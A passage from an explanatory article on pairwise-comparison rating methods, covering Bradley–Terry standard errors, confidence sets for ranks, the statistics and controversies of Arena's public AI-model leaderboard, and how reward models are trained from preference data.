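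$$\frac{4}{d_i} + \frac{4}{d_j},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of games $i$ has played. Two players with 100 games each have a standard error of 0.28, or 49 Elo points, whether or not they have met and however many other players there are.

In a poorly connected schedule, the arrangement of the games matters as well as their number. Suppose ten equally strong players play 900 games in total. If they form a chain, with 100 games between each pair of neighbours, the variances of the nine estimated differences add up, and the standard error of the difference between the two end players is 0.6. If every pair plays 20 games instead, the standard error is 0.2 for any two players. The chain would need nine times as many games to match that for its end players.

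A better fitting method would not remove this disadvantage. In *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) studied schedules in which every linked pair has met many times. They gave a method whose relative error grows with the square root of the graph's resistance, and proved that no method can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors.

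Comparisons are least certain across a bottleneck. Suppose the only matches between two national leagues are four even ones between the same two clubs. The conductance of that link is 1, so any comparison between clubs in different leagues has a standard error of at least 1, however many domestic games they play. The estimated odds could then be off by a factor of seven in either direction.

### Players of different eras

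Tennis has a bottleneck of this kind between eras, because only chains of opponents link champions who never played each other. Fang and colleagues measured how well connected such networks are with the normalised spectral gap. The gap is zero if the graph is in two pieces, and small if removing relatively few links would split it into two large parts. It is 0.053 for men's professional tennis from 1980 to 2024, 0.532 for contests among 52 vervet monkeys, and 0.665 for a random schedule of 1,000 items, although the random schedule had only 16,481 comparisons and the tennis data had 125,137 matches.

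Han and colleagues calculated effective resistances for a similar set of tennis results, covering 1,076 players with at least 20 matches each. Only 11% of the possible pairs had met. The standard errors ranged from 0.095 to 0.638, or from 17 to 111 Elo points, and the middle 90% lay between 0.150 and 0.448.

To check the intervals, they treated the fitted scores as the truth and simulated the whole schedule 1,000 times. They reported nine pairs of players, four of which had never met. The 95% intervals contained the true difference in 93.6% to 96.4% of the simulations, depending on the pair. Indirect comparisons can therefore give reliable intervals when the model is correct.

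The distance between eras seems to add less to these standard errors than the low spectral gap suggests. The rough formula above, which ignores eras, gives 0.23 for two players who each have the median number of matches, 146. For two players with 21 matches each, the fewest in the data, it gives 0.62, close to the largest standard error in the network. Most of the uncertainty due to luck therefore seems to come from short careers. Presumably neighbouring generations played each other often enough to link the eras fairly well.

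The simulation also kept each player's strength constant throughout a career, and this assumption is a bigger problem. Suppose players tend to meet the next generation when they are past their best, so that each generation looks 0.2 stronger than it should relative to the one before. Over four generations the error grows to 0.8, more than the largest standard error in the network. Young players also meet older ones before reaching their own peak, which works in the other direction. More matches would not reduce the error, but a model with time-varying scores might, if it described ageing correctly.

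### Does the formula hold when the league keeps growing?

The textbook justification for these standard errors assumes that the number of results grows while the number of unknown scores stays fixed. But rating systems usually grow by adding players, each with another unknown score, and maximum likelihood can fail then. In Neyman and Scott's classic example, someone weighs many objects twice each on the same scales to estimate the variance of the scales' errors. As the number of objects grows, the maximum likelihood estimate approaches half the true value.

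Simons and Yao (1999), in *Asymptotics when the number of parameters tends to infinity*, showed that a round robin avoids this problem. As the number of teams grows, the estimated scores approach the true ones, and their errors approach a bell curve. This happens because each new team plays all the existing teams, which adds information about them. Even if each pair meets only once, a team in a league of 1,000 has 999 results for estimating its single score.

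Large leagues rarely play full round robins, so later researchers studied how many games can be left out. Yan, Yang and Xu (2012), in *Sparse Paired Comparisons in the Bradley-Terry Model*, allowed some pairs never to meet. Other researchers studied random schedules, in which each pair meets with the same small probability. In a league of $n$ players, the average number of opponents per player must be at least about $\log n$, or some player will probably have none. Fang and colleagues describe how proofs approached this limit. A 2020 result required about $(\log n)^3$ opponents per player, which is about 330 in a league of 1,000. By 2022 a constant multiple of $\log n$ was enough, and $\log 1{,}000$ is about 7. A 2023 proof showed that the errors follow a bell curve in schedules nearly as sparse.

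Real schedules are far less even than these random ones. In the tennis data, some players have 70 times as many matches as others. The result that Han, Luo and Xu published in October 2026 covers any fixed schedule that is well enough connected, provided the true scores stay within a limited range. With high probability, and up to a constant factor, the error in every score difference is at most

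$$\sqrt{R_{ij}\log n} + \frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda_2}.$$

The first term is the standard error of that pair, with an allowance for checking all pairs at once. The second term depends on how well the whole schedule is connected, through $\lambda_2$, a version of the spectral gap that also grows with the number of games. Earlier results for general schedules needed further conditions, such as a limit on how unequal the numbers of games could be.

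The usual 95% interval works only if the first term is clearly larger than the second, so intervals are least trustworthy for the items with the most data. In one simulation with 8,192 items, Han and colleagues gave 20 of them many more comparisons, raising their average number of opponents from about 70 to about 6,550. The typical error in the differences among those 20 fell from 0.34 to 0.039, but their 95% intervals contained the true values much less often than before. Intervals for the other items still worked.

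The cause is a small bias. Suppose two items, with true scores of 0.69 and −0.69, are each compared 100 times with each of 2,046 others whose true scores are all 0. The standard error of the difference between the two items is only 0.0066, but maximum likelihood overestimates the difference by about 0.0075 on average. A 95% interval would therefore contain the true difference only about 80% of the time. Han and colleagues used GPT-6 to find this example. The bias is little more than one Elo point, so it hardly affects a forecast, but it matters when someone claims to have separated two nearly equal items with a huge number of comparisons.

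### Why separate intervals don't give ranks

Readers of a ranking usually want to know whether an item is really first, or at least in the top five. Calculating a separate interval for each score and checking which ones overlap can miss real differences or suggest false ones.

Checking whether two items' 95% intervals overlap is too cautious a way to compare them. If each score has an independent error with standard error $s$, the intervals overlap until the scores are $3.9s$ apart. But the standard error of the difference is $1.4s$, so a gap of $2.8s$ is enough to tell the items apart.

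The overlaps also depend on where one puts the zero. Suppose analysts put it at the score of an item that has played only four games. They then measure every other score against that item, so each has a standard error of at least 1. All the intervals will be wide and many will overlap, even if the other items have played one another thousands of times.

The method can overstate how certain a rank is, because a rank depends on many scores at once. If ten 95% intervals have independent errors, the chance that all ten contain their true scores is about 60%. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, note both kinds of failure and conclude that valid rank sets should be based on score differences.

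Another way to repair the separate intervals is to widen some of them. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) summarises a method that Gao and colleagues published in 2023. The method calculates a 95% interval for the item of interest and slightly wider intervals for the others, then counts how many of the wider intervals lie entirely above or entirely below the first.

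### A set of possible ranks

The more direct method starts with an interval for every score difference:

$$(\hat u_i - \hat u_j) \pm c\,\sqrt{R_{ij}}.$$

The multiplier $c$ has to be large enough that all the intervals are right at once 95% of the time. If the whole interval for $i$ minus $j$ is above zero, $i$ is certainly better than $j$ at that level of confidence. If it includes zero, the order of the two remains open. For a given item among $M$, let $a$ be the number of items that are certainly better and $b$ the number that are certainly worse. Its possible ranks are then

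$$a + 1,\; a + 2,\; \ldots,\; M - b.$$

In a league of ten, a team with two certainly better rivals and five certainly worse ones must be third, fourth or fifth. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if all the intervals contain the true differences, every order they settle is correct, so each item's set of possible ranks contains its true rank. It counts an item as certainly in the top five if its worst possible rank is fifth or better.

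To find $c$, one simulates errors in the scores from a normal distribution with the estimated variances and correlations. In each simulation, one divides the error in every difference by its standard error and records the largest absolute value. $c$ is the value that this maximum exceeds in only 5% of simulations. For ten items with equal amounts of data, $c$ is about 3.2 if the sets for all ten items must be right at once. For a single item chosen in advance, only its nine differences matter, and about 2.7 is enough.

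For the league of three teams the multiplier is about 2.34. The interval for A's lead over C widens to between −0.8 and 3.8, and those for A over B and B over C run from −1.4 to 2.9. All three include zero, so each team could be first, second or third. If the teams played more games and kept winning three out of four against the next team down, with A also winning three out of four against C, the ranks would gradually settle:

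| Games per pair | Possible ranks of A | Possible ranks of B | Possible ranks of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| 12 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 2–3 |
| 40 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

After 12 games per pair, A is certainly better than C, but B could still rank first, second or third. Neighbours in a ranking are the hardest to separate, and a long league table has many that are closer in strength than these.

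One can instead test each pair for a significant difference and count the significant differences. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) do this in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* with Holm's correction, which applies the strictest threshold to the most significant test and loosens it for each subsequent test until one fails. *csranks* (2024) describes an R package that calculates confidence sets for ranks, for example of countries by their students' test results.

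### What the bootstrap can and can't do

The bootstrap is a common way to get intervals without a formula. It draws games at random from the actual results, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original data, and then refits the scores. After doing this hundreds of times, it takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates AI agents by the games they play, uses 500 such resamples. It draws separately for each order of the two players, because the first player's seat or colour can affect the result, and it discards resamples where the fit does not converge.

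Those discards would matter in a small league. If one resamples the four games of each pair in the three-team league, about one resample in six contains an unbeaten or winless team and so has no finite scores. Discarding these resamples removes the most lopsided results and makes the intervals too narrow.

The bootstrap has a worse problem if one records each item's rank in every resample and uses the middle 95% of those ranks as an interval. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulated leaderboards of 10 or 30 models, these intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were equal, but only 66% of the time when some were. Intervals based on pairwise tests contained the true ranks at least 98% of the time in both cases.

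If five models are exactly equal, each could reasonably take any place from first to fifth, and Neuhof and Benjamini require each model's rank interval to include all five places. One model will still lead in the actual results by luck. The bootstrap draws from those results, so the lucky model also leads in most resamples and rarely falls to fifth, which makes its interval too short.

Resampling does work well for finding the multiplier $c$, because it is then used to estimate errors in score differences, which vary smoothly, and the ranks are found afterwards by counting. *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses simulated results in this way, and Fang and colleagues describe a related bootstrap as effective for ranks.

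### What counts as one result?

All these methods require knowing which results are independent. If 50 people each vote 20 times between the same two items, and no one changes their choice, the 1,000 votes contain little more information than 50.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, show how much this choice can matter. They compared 15 AI models on a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, using 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt, for 570,000 answers per model. When they treated every answer as a separate result, each model had exactly one possible rank. When they averaged the answers within each subject and treated the 57 averages as the results, many of the models' sets of possible ranks overlapped, and three models could have been fourth. The models' average scores were the same in both analyses. The first analysis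 describes performance on these particular questions, but people usually want to know how the models would compare on new subjects, which the second describes.

With enough data, one can be certain of even a trivial difference. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore suggest choosing a margin in advance, such as two percentage points of accuracy, and counting one model as better only if its lead clearly exceeds that margin.

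### Ranks of AI models by type of prompt

Avelar Menendez and colleagues applied rank sets to visitors' votes from the website Arena, leaving out ties. They suspected that the best model depends on the prompt, so they gave each model a base score and an adjustment for each of ten tags, such as code, mathematics and creativity. A model's score for a prompt is its base score plus the adjustments for that prompt's tags.

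The first set of data contained about 140,000 votes, from which they took those on ten models of 2024 and 2025. The table shows the estimated rank of five of these models for prompts with a single tag, followed by the possible ranks at 95% confidence:

| Model | Code | Creativity | Specificity | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–7) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1) | 2 (1–7) |
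| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) | 1 (1–7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 (1–8) | 7 (2–9) | 5 (2–9) | 4 (1–7) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10) | 8 (2–10) | 9 (7–10) |

Most of the estimated order is uncertain. Across the ten models and ten tags, the average set contains nearly seven of the ten ranks. Only two of the 100 sets contain a single rank, those for Grok-4 on specificity (first) and Amazon Nova Pro on creativity (last).

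Each of these sets has a 95% chance of being right on its own, so on average about five of the 100 will be wrong. Someone who picks the two most striking sets after seeing all 100 should be less than 95% sure of them.

Real prompts usually have several tags, and some differences between models are clearer for such prompts. For a complex coding prompt with six tags, Qwen-Max was second, with possible ranks from first to third, and Grok-4 was certainly last. For a creative prompt, Grok-4 was certainly first and Qwen-Max was ninth, with possible ranks from fourth to tenth. A single ranking for all prompts would not show this reversal. These results depend on the assumption that the effects of different tags add up. Grok-4 was fifth for prompts tagged only as code, and its last place comes from adding six adjustments.

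In a second analysis, Avelar Menendez and colleagues used about 55,000 older votes and let the scores of five models from 2023 change with the length of the prompt. Length is in tokens, which are words or parts of words. This time the sets for all five models hold at once with 95% confidence:

| Prompt length | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 2.1 | Vicuna-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
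| 14–88 tokens | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 5 |
| 240–351 tokens | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 3–5 | 1–5 |
| 470–974 tokens | 1–3 | 1–5 | 2–5 | 2–5 | 1–5 |
| Over 1,127 tokens | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 |

For short prompts the order is almost settled, but for very long ones the votes don't rule out any rank for any of the five models. The models may still differ in how well they handle long prompts. The analysis assumes that each model's score changes with length along a straight line, and a small error in the slope of a line becomes a large error far along it. None of the differences between the models' slopes was statistically clear, so the sets were bound to widen to all five ranks as the prompts got longer. Avelar Menendez and colleagues suggest that when the ranks are this uncertain, it may be better to choose a model by its price or speed.

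## What happens when AI models are the contestants?

Arena, the website that ranks AI models by public vote, hides the names of the two competing models until the visitor has voted. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking counts only votes made before the names appear and excludes votes between models that the visitor picked. By 22 November 2026, Arena had collected 9.2 million votes on text answers from 427 models (Arena, 2026).

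Arena discards some of these votes before it calculates anything. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), limiting repeats of very common prompts removes about 10% of votes, and filtering out conversations in which the visitor tried to find out a model's name removes less than 4%. Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from people whose choices look arbitrary.

### From votes to ratings

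LMSYS, the research group that started the site as Chatbot Arena, at first updated the ratings with the Elo rule after each vote. In December 2023 it switched to fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that this made the ratings much more stable. The new method suits AI models because, unlike chess players, they usually don't change after release, so there's no reason to give recent votes more weight than older ones. The code is public, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* includes examples from professional basketball and video-game tournaments.

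The ratings use the chess scale. Their level is fixed by always giving 1,114 points to an old model called Mixtral 8x7B, according to Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), who tested the ranking in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*.

Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model, which narrows the gaps between ratings but hardly affects the order at the top. In mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led GPT-4-1106-preview, an OpenAI model from 2023, by 213 points, which means an expected result of 77%. In a version of the ranking that Arena calculates without ties, the top eight models came in the same order, but Carbon's lead was 305 points, which means an expected result of 85%. The two results are consistent, since about 23% of Carbon's votes were ties, and a model that ties 23% of the time and wins 85% of the rest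 has an average result of 0.77 × 85% + 0.23 × 50%, or 77%.

Counting a tie as half a win for each model doesn't predict how often two models will tie. The Davidson and Rao–Kupper formulas do, but a single tie parameter doesn't fit chatbots well. Giving every pair its own parameter would mean estimating 90,951 parameters for 427 models. A workable compromise is to give each model its own tendency to tie and calculate a pair's tie parameter from the two tendencies. This fits Arena's votes markedly better than a single parameter does. The improvement matters more for forecasting votes than for ranking models.

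### Adjusting for style

Visitors may like an answer because it is long or neatly laid out. LMSYS (2024) therefore added terms to the model for four features: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The log-odds that A's answer wins become

$$u_A - u_B + \sum_k \beta_k z_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers in feature $k$. The fit estimates each $\beta_k$ from the votes along with the scores, just as it would estimate home advantage.

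Suppose that when two answers differ only in length and one is twice as long, visitors prefer the longer one 60% of the time. The extra length then raises the log-odds of winning by 0.41, or 70 Elo points. Without an adjustment for length, a model that always wrote twice as much as its rivals would be rated 70 points too high.

But a longer answer may also be better because it contains more. Nobody assigns lengths at random, so if long answers tend to be more thorough in ways the statistical model has no term for, the length term includes some of that real quality, and adjusting for length removes it. The effects of style also depend on the task. In August 2025 Arena found that they were different for answers based on web searches, and went back to the unadjusted ranking for those answers while it studied the effects.

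Arena later used the same method for two new biases, adding a term for each. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. In these votes, visitors favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

### Choosing the pairs

In a sports league, teams usually play about equally often. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, says that public models typically have equal chances of appearing in a battle, with adjustments for ranking quality and visitors' experience. Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% include only public models.

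These adjustments have been large. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of Arena's practices, found that on some days in early 2025 a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors prefer that.

The Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit the results of every pair exactly, so its scores are a compromise, and the pairs with the most votes influence them most. Extra votes on some pairs can therefore push scores up or down, whereas if the model were exactly true, they would only make the scores more precise. To reduce this effect, Arena has given less weight since July 2025 to votes from match-ups that occur often. This widens the intervals around the scores, because some votes now count for less.

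Models also stop competing. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on the opponents and prompts of its time, so comparing it with a current model is difficult in the same way as comparing tennis players from different eras. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models.

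### Who is ahead?

The table shows the eight highest ratings that Arena published in mid-November 2026, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Developer | Rating | Votes | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
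| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1,502 ± 5 | 20,511 | 3–14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 1,501 ± 4 | 64,260 | 3–14 |

By 22 November, none of these ratings had moved by more than 2 points. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, had entered the ranking at 1,512, level with Muse Wonder.

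The intervals are about as wide as one would expect. For a model with 4,273 votes, the rough formula in the last section gives a standard error of $2/\sqrt{4{,}273}$, or 5.3 Elo points, and therefore an interval of about ±10.

The possible ranks in the table match those found by checking which intervals overlap, so they are too cautious for comparing any one pair. If the errors in the ratings are independent, Carbon leads Muse Wonder by 15 ± 12 points and Argon leads it by 11 ± 8, so either lead would be distinguishable from zero if that pair had been chosen in advance. Carbon leads Argon by 4 ± 11, so either could be the stronger model.

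Being right about all 28 pairs at once requires margins of error about 1.5 times as wide. With these, both Google models still lead all five Claude models, though Carbon only barely leads Claude Opus 5.5. Muse Wonder could be level with any of the other seven models, and the order of the Claude models remains unsettled.

Even the clear leads are small. Carbon's 25-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 corresponds to an expected score of 54%, counting each tie as half a win. That figure is an average over visitors who may want quite different things from an answer, a problem that a later section discusses.

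### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes one would have to delete to change the top model. Testing every possible set of votes is infeasible, since there are 1.65 billion ways to choose just two votes from 57,477. They instead estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models.

The approximation is easiest to see for one model, ignoring the small changes in its opponents' scores. Let $y$ be 1 if the model won a vote and 0 if it lost, let $p$ be its fitted chance of winning, and let $I$ be the sum of $p(1-p)$ over all its votes. Deleting that vote changes its score by about

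$$-\frac{y - p}{I}.$$

Deleting a loss raises a model's score most when the loss was an upset. The increase is $0.5/I$ if the model had a 50% chance of winning, and $0.95/I$ if it had a 95% chance against a very weak opponent.

The method ranks the votes by their estimated effect on the gap, deletes the most influential ones, and refits the model to the rest. The refit is exact, so every change of leader that Huang and colleagues report does occur when those votes are deleted. But the search may miss some changes, so a ranking for which it finds none could still be fragile.

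In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-0125-preview ranked first and GPT-4-1106-preview second. Deleting two votes swapped their order. In those votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Huang and colleagues showed the two prompts and their answers to GPT-5.1, which judged both votes to be untypical of what users prefer. Deleting three votes was enough to change which models were in the top five.

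This mostly shows how close the two models were. Suppose GPT-4-1106-preview had 5,000 votes with an average $p(1-p)$ of 0.2, so that $I$ is 1,000. Deleting two losses that each had a 5% chance of happening would raise its score by 0.0019, or a third of an Elo point, while the standard error of its rating would be over 5 points. With numbers like these, the intervals would have given no reason to call either model better. Nearly three years after their release, both models have over 90,000 votes, and Arena still rates each at 1,313 ± 4.

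Larger gaps take more deletions to close, but the required percentage also depends on how much data there is. If two models have 5,000 votes each and a gap of two standard errors, and each deleted vote closes the gap by $0.8/I$, closing it would take about 110 deletions, or 1.1% of their votes. With 100,000 votes each, a gap of two standard errors is much smaller in points, and 500 deletions, or 0.25%, would close it. A big data set can therefore fail a fixed 1% test even if its leader is statistically clear.

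Huang and colleagues ran the same check on other sets of results:

| Data | Judge | Deletions that change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| Men's tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
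| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench was the most stable. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because experts judged the answers and because its 80 questions were designed to separate good models from bad ones, whereas Arena takes whatever its visitors ask. Better questions and judges probably help. But basketball has no careless voters, and changing its leader required deleting a smaller share of results than in most of the chatbot data.

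A simpler explanation is that MT-bench had a clear leader and few votes. It compared only six models, so each had about 1,100 votes, and $I$ would be about 220. Even if each of the 92 deleted votes moved the gap by only $0.4/I$, GPT-4 must have led Claude-v1 by nearly 30 Elo points, roughly 90 times the shift in the example with two deleted votes.

Adding false votes is a more practical worry than deleting real ones. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Min and others in which a few hundred rigged votes, among 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the ranking. Someone rigging votes must work out which model wrote each answer, which other researchers have shown is possible.

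### The best of several tries

A company about to release a model usually has several candidate versions. Arena lets it enter them under code names, see their results, and then release whichever it likes. Singh and colleagues found 27 such variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and 10 from Google between January and March. Only the released version gets a public rating. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.)

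This would give a company an advantage even if all its variants were identical. Suppose ten identical models are tested, and each one's rating has an independent error with standard error $s$. The highest rating is below the true value plus $xs$ only if all ten are, which has probability

$$\Phi(x)^{10}.$$

For $x = 1.5$ this is almost exactly 50%, so half the time the best of ten looks better than it is by at least 1.5 standard errors. The average excess is 1.54 standard errors. No single rating is biased, and the bias comes entirely from keeping the highest. It grows slowly with the number of tries:

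| Identical variants | Average excess in standard errors | In points, after 1,000 votes each | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

The points come from the same rough formula as before, and 1,000 votes is the minimum that Arena requires for a rating.

Singh and colleagues simulated a much larger effect, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, though elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points for 20 variants. For noise alone to produce the 100-point gain, each rating would need a standard error of 65 points, which means about 29 votes per variant. The simulated variants must therefore have differed in quality.

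One can work out how much. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the observed ratings have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\tau^2 + s^2}$, and the best of ten exceeds the average by 1.54 times that. When both the true ratings and the errors follow bell curves, the part of the excess due to noise is

$$\frac{s^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}.$$

With 1,000 votes per variant, $s$ is 11 points. Noise then accounts for about 3 points of a total gain of 100 from ten variants, and for 8 or 9 points of the gain of 50 from 20 variants. Noise matters less when the variants really differ than when they are identical, because the variant with the highest rating is more often a truly better one.

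Real variants may differ much less than those in the simulation. Arena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and that the 100-point figure did not correspond to anything on its site. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table above gives 14 points for that case, and about 12 if 30% of votes are ties, since a tie adds less noise than a win or a loss. Arena therefore seems to be right about the size of the bias from noise.

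### Two tests on the real site

Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with intervals of about ±21 points, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the difference is ordinary statistical noise because the intervals overlap. The 17-point gap is indeed only about 1.1 standard errors. But the experiment was meant to show that a company can gain from such noise if it is allowed to publish just the higher score, and here it would have. With two identical copies at this level of uncertainty, publishing the higher score adds about 6 points on average.

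Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is a little over two standard errors, so visitors probably liked one version more than the other. Both had done well enough in Cohere's internal tests to qualify for the final round of selection.

It is harder to say whether such a gain is unfair. Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is good, and its visitors do prefer the version with the higher true rating. But a company that can try 27 versions may outrank a rival that enters only one, even if the rival's models are better on average. A version chosen to please visitors in short chats may also be worse at other work.

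The version of Llama 4 that Meta promoted on the Arena leaderboard was not the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the public version separately and changed its rules.

Private tests also give companies more prompts from visitors, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data that was 70% from Arena, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It gained little on other tests. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, so this doesn't show that ratings from human votes would rise as much. It's still reasonable to expect some gain from training on the kind of question that visitors ask.

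### What Arena changed

The bias from noise shrinks when new votes arrive after the choice. If ten identical variants get 1,000 votes each, the highest-rated one starts about 17 points too high. After 4,000 new votes, the old ones make up a fifth of its total, so the excess falls to about 3 points. Ignoring the old votes would remove the excess immediately. Neither remedy affects the advantage of picking a version that visitors really prefer.

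Arena at first promised to mark a score as provisional until a model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if its developer had tested more than ten variants at once. Under a rule introduced in September 2025, any model that Arena tested anonymously before its release has a "preliminary" score until it has enough fresh votes, though the policy doesn't specify a number. A developer that wants a score published before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.

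Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the scores of all private variants and to set a public limit on their number, for example three at a time. But Arena's current policy still allows several variants, subject to its capacity. Arena shares the results of private tests only with the developer, who can also withdraw a model before the test is complete.

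## How does the same model become a reward model?

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra final layer that turns the network's internal representation of a prompt and an answer into a single number. Developers train it on preference data by maximum likelihood, just as one would fit team ratings to a league's results. Christiano and co-authors did this in 2017 and Ouyang and co-authors in 2022, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) still treats it as the standard method.

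### The loss

Suppose there are $N$ comparisons, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. Write $\theta$ for all the weights in the network. Training looks for the weights that minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y^+) - r_\theta(x, y^-)\big).$$

This is the log loss that forecasters use for tennis matches, with the network's scores in place of the players' ratings. A network that gives every answer the same score has a loss of 0.693, the same as a forecaster who gives each player a 50% chance of winning every match.

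Let $p$ be the probability that the network currently gives to the judge's actual choice. Raising the preferred answer's score increases the log-likelihood at a rate of $1 - p$, and raising the rejected answer's score lowers it at the same rate. This is Elo's actual result minus expected result, where the result is 1 because the preferred answer won. But the scores are outputs of a network, so training has to change the weights that produce them. One step of size $\mu$ is

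$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \mu(1 - p)\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x, y^+) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x, y^-)\big].$$

The expression in square brackets measures how much each weight affects the gap between the two scores. If every answer had its own weight, equal to its score, the bracket would be 1 for the preferred answer, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for all the others, and the step would be exactly the Elo update. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* explains that in both cases a surprising result causes a large change and an expected one a small change.

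A chess game changes only the ratings of its two players, but one comparison can change a reward model's scores for many answers. Suppose an answer's score is $w_1$ times its number of worked examples plus $w_2$ times its number of errors, and both weights start at 0. A judge prefers an answer with one worked example and no errors to an answer with one error and no examples. Here $p$ is 0.5, so with $\mu = 0.2$ the step raises $w_1$ to 0.1 and lowers $w_2$ to −0.1. The preferred answer now leads by 0.2, which gives it a 55% chance of being preferred if the two are compared again. The step also lowers the score of every other answer with more errors than worked examples, including answers to other prompts that nobody has compared.

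### One comparison per answer

The table uses the sizes that Fang and colleagues list for four sets of data:

| Data | Comparisons | Items | Comparisons per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA basketball | 72,600 | 30 teams | 4,840 |
| Men's tennis | 130,000 | 1,800 players | 144 |
| Chatbot Arena | 136,000 | 53 AI models | about 5,100 |
| HH-RLHF | 160,000 | 320,000 answers | 1 |

The AI company Anthropic collected the HH-RLHF preference data and described the process in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful reply and continued from it, which gave about four comparisons per conversation. In about 44,000 of the comparisons, they instead tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic left out comparisons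 in which the worker had only the weakest preference.

Each answer appears once, so the comparison graph consists of 160,000 separate pairs, and every maximum likelihood score is plus or minus infinity. The prior with two fictitious games per item makes the scores finite, but every winner gets 0.53 and every loser gets −0.53, so the scores add no information beyond the votes.

Collecting enough comparisons to connect the graph would be expensive. If pairs were chosen at random, each of the 320,000 answers would need to be compared with about 13 others. That would take about 2 million comparisons, nearly all between answers to different prompts. Even then, developers would lack the scores they need most, those of answers the language model has not written yet.

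### Predicting scores from features

Sports forecasters face the same problem when a club joins a new division, since it has no results there. They can still predict its score from covariates such as the market value of its squad. In a plain-language account of their work, Sun, Shen and Ton compare reward modelling to this kind of forecast. A general formula for the score of item $i$ is

$$u_i = a_i + v^\top x_i,$$

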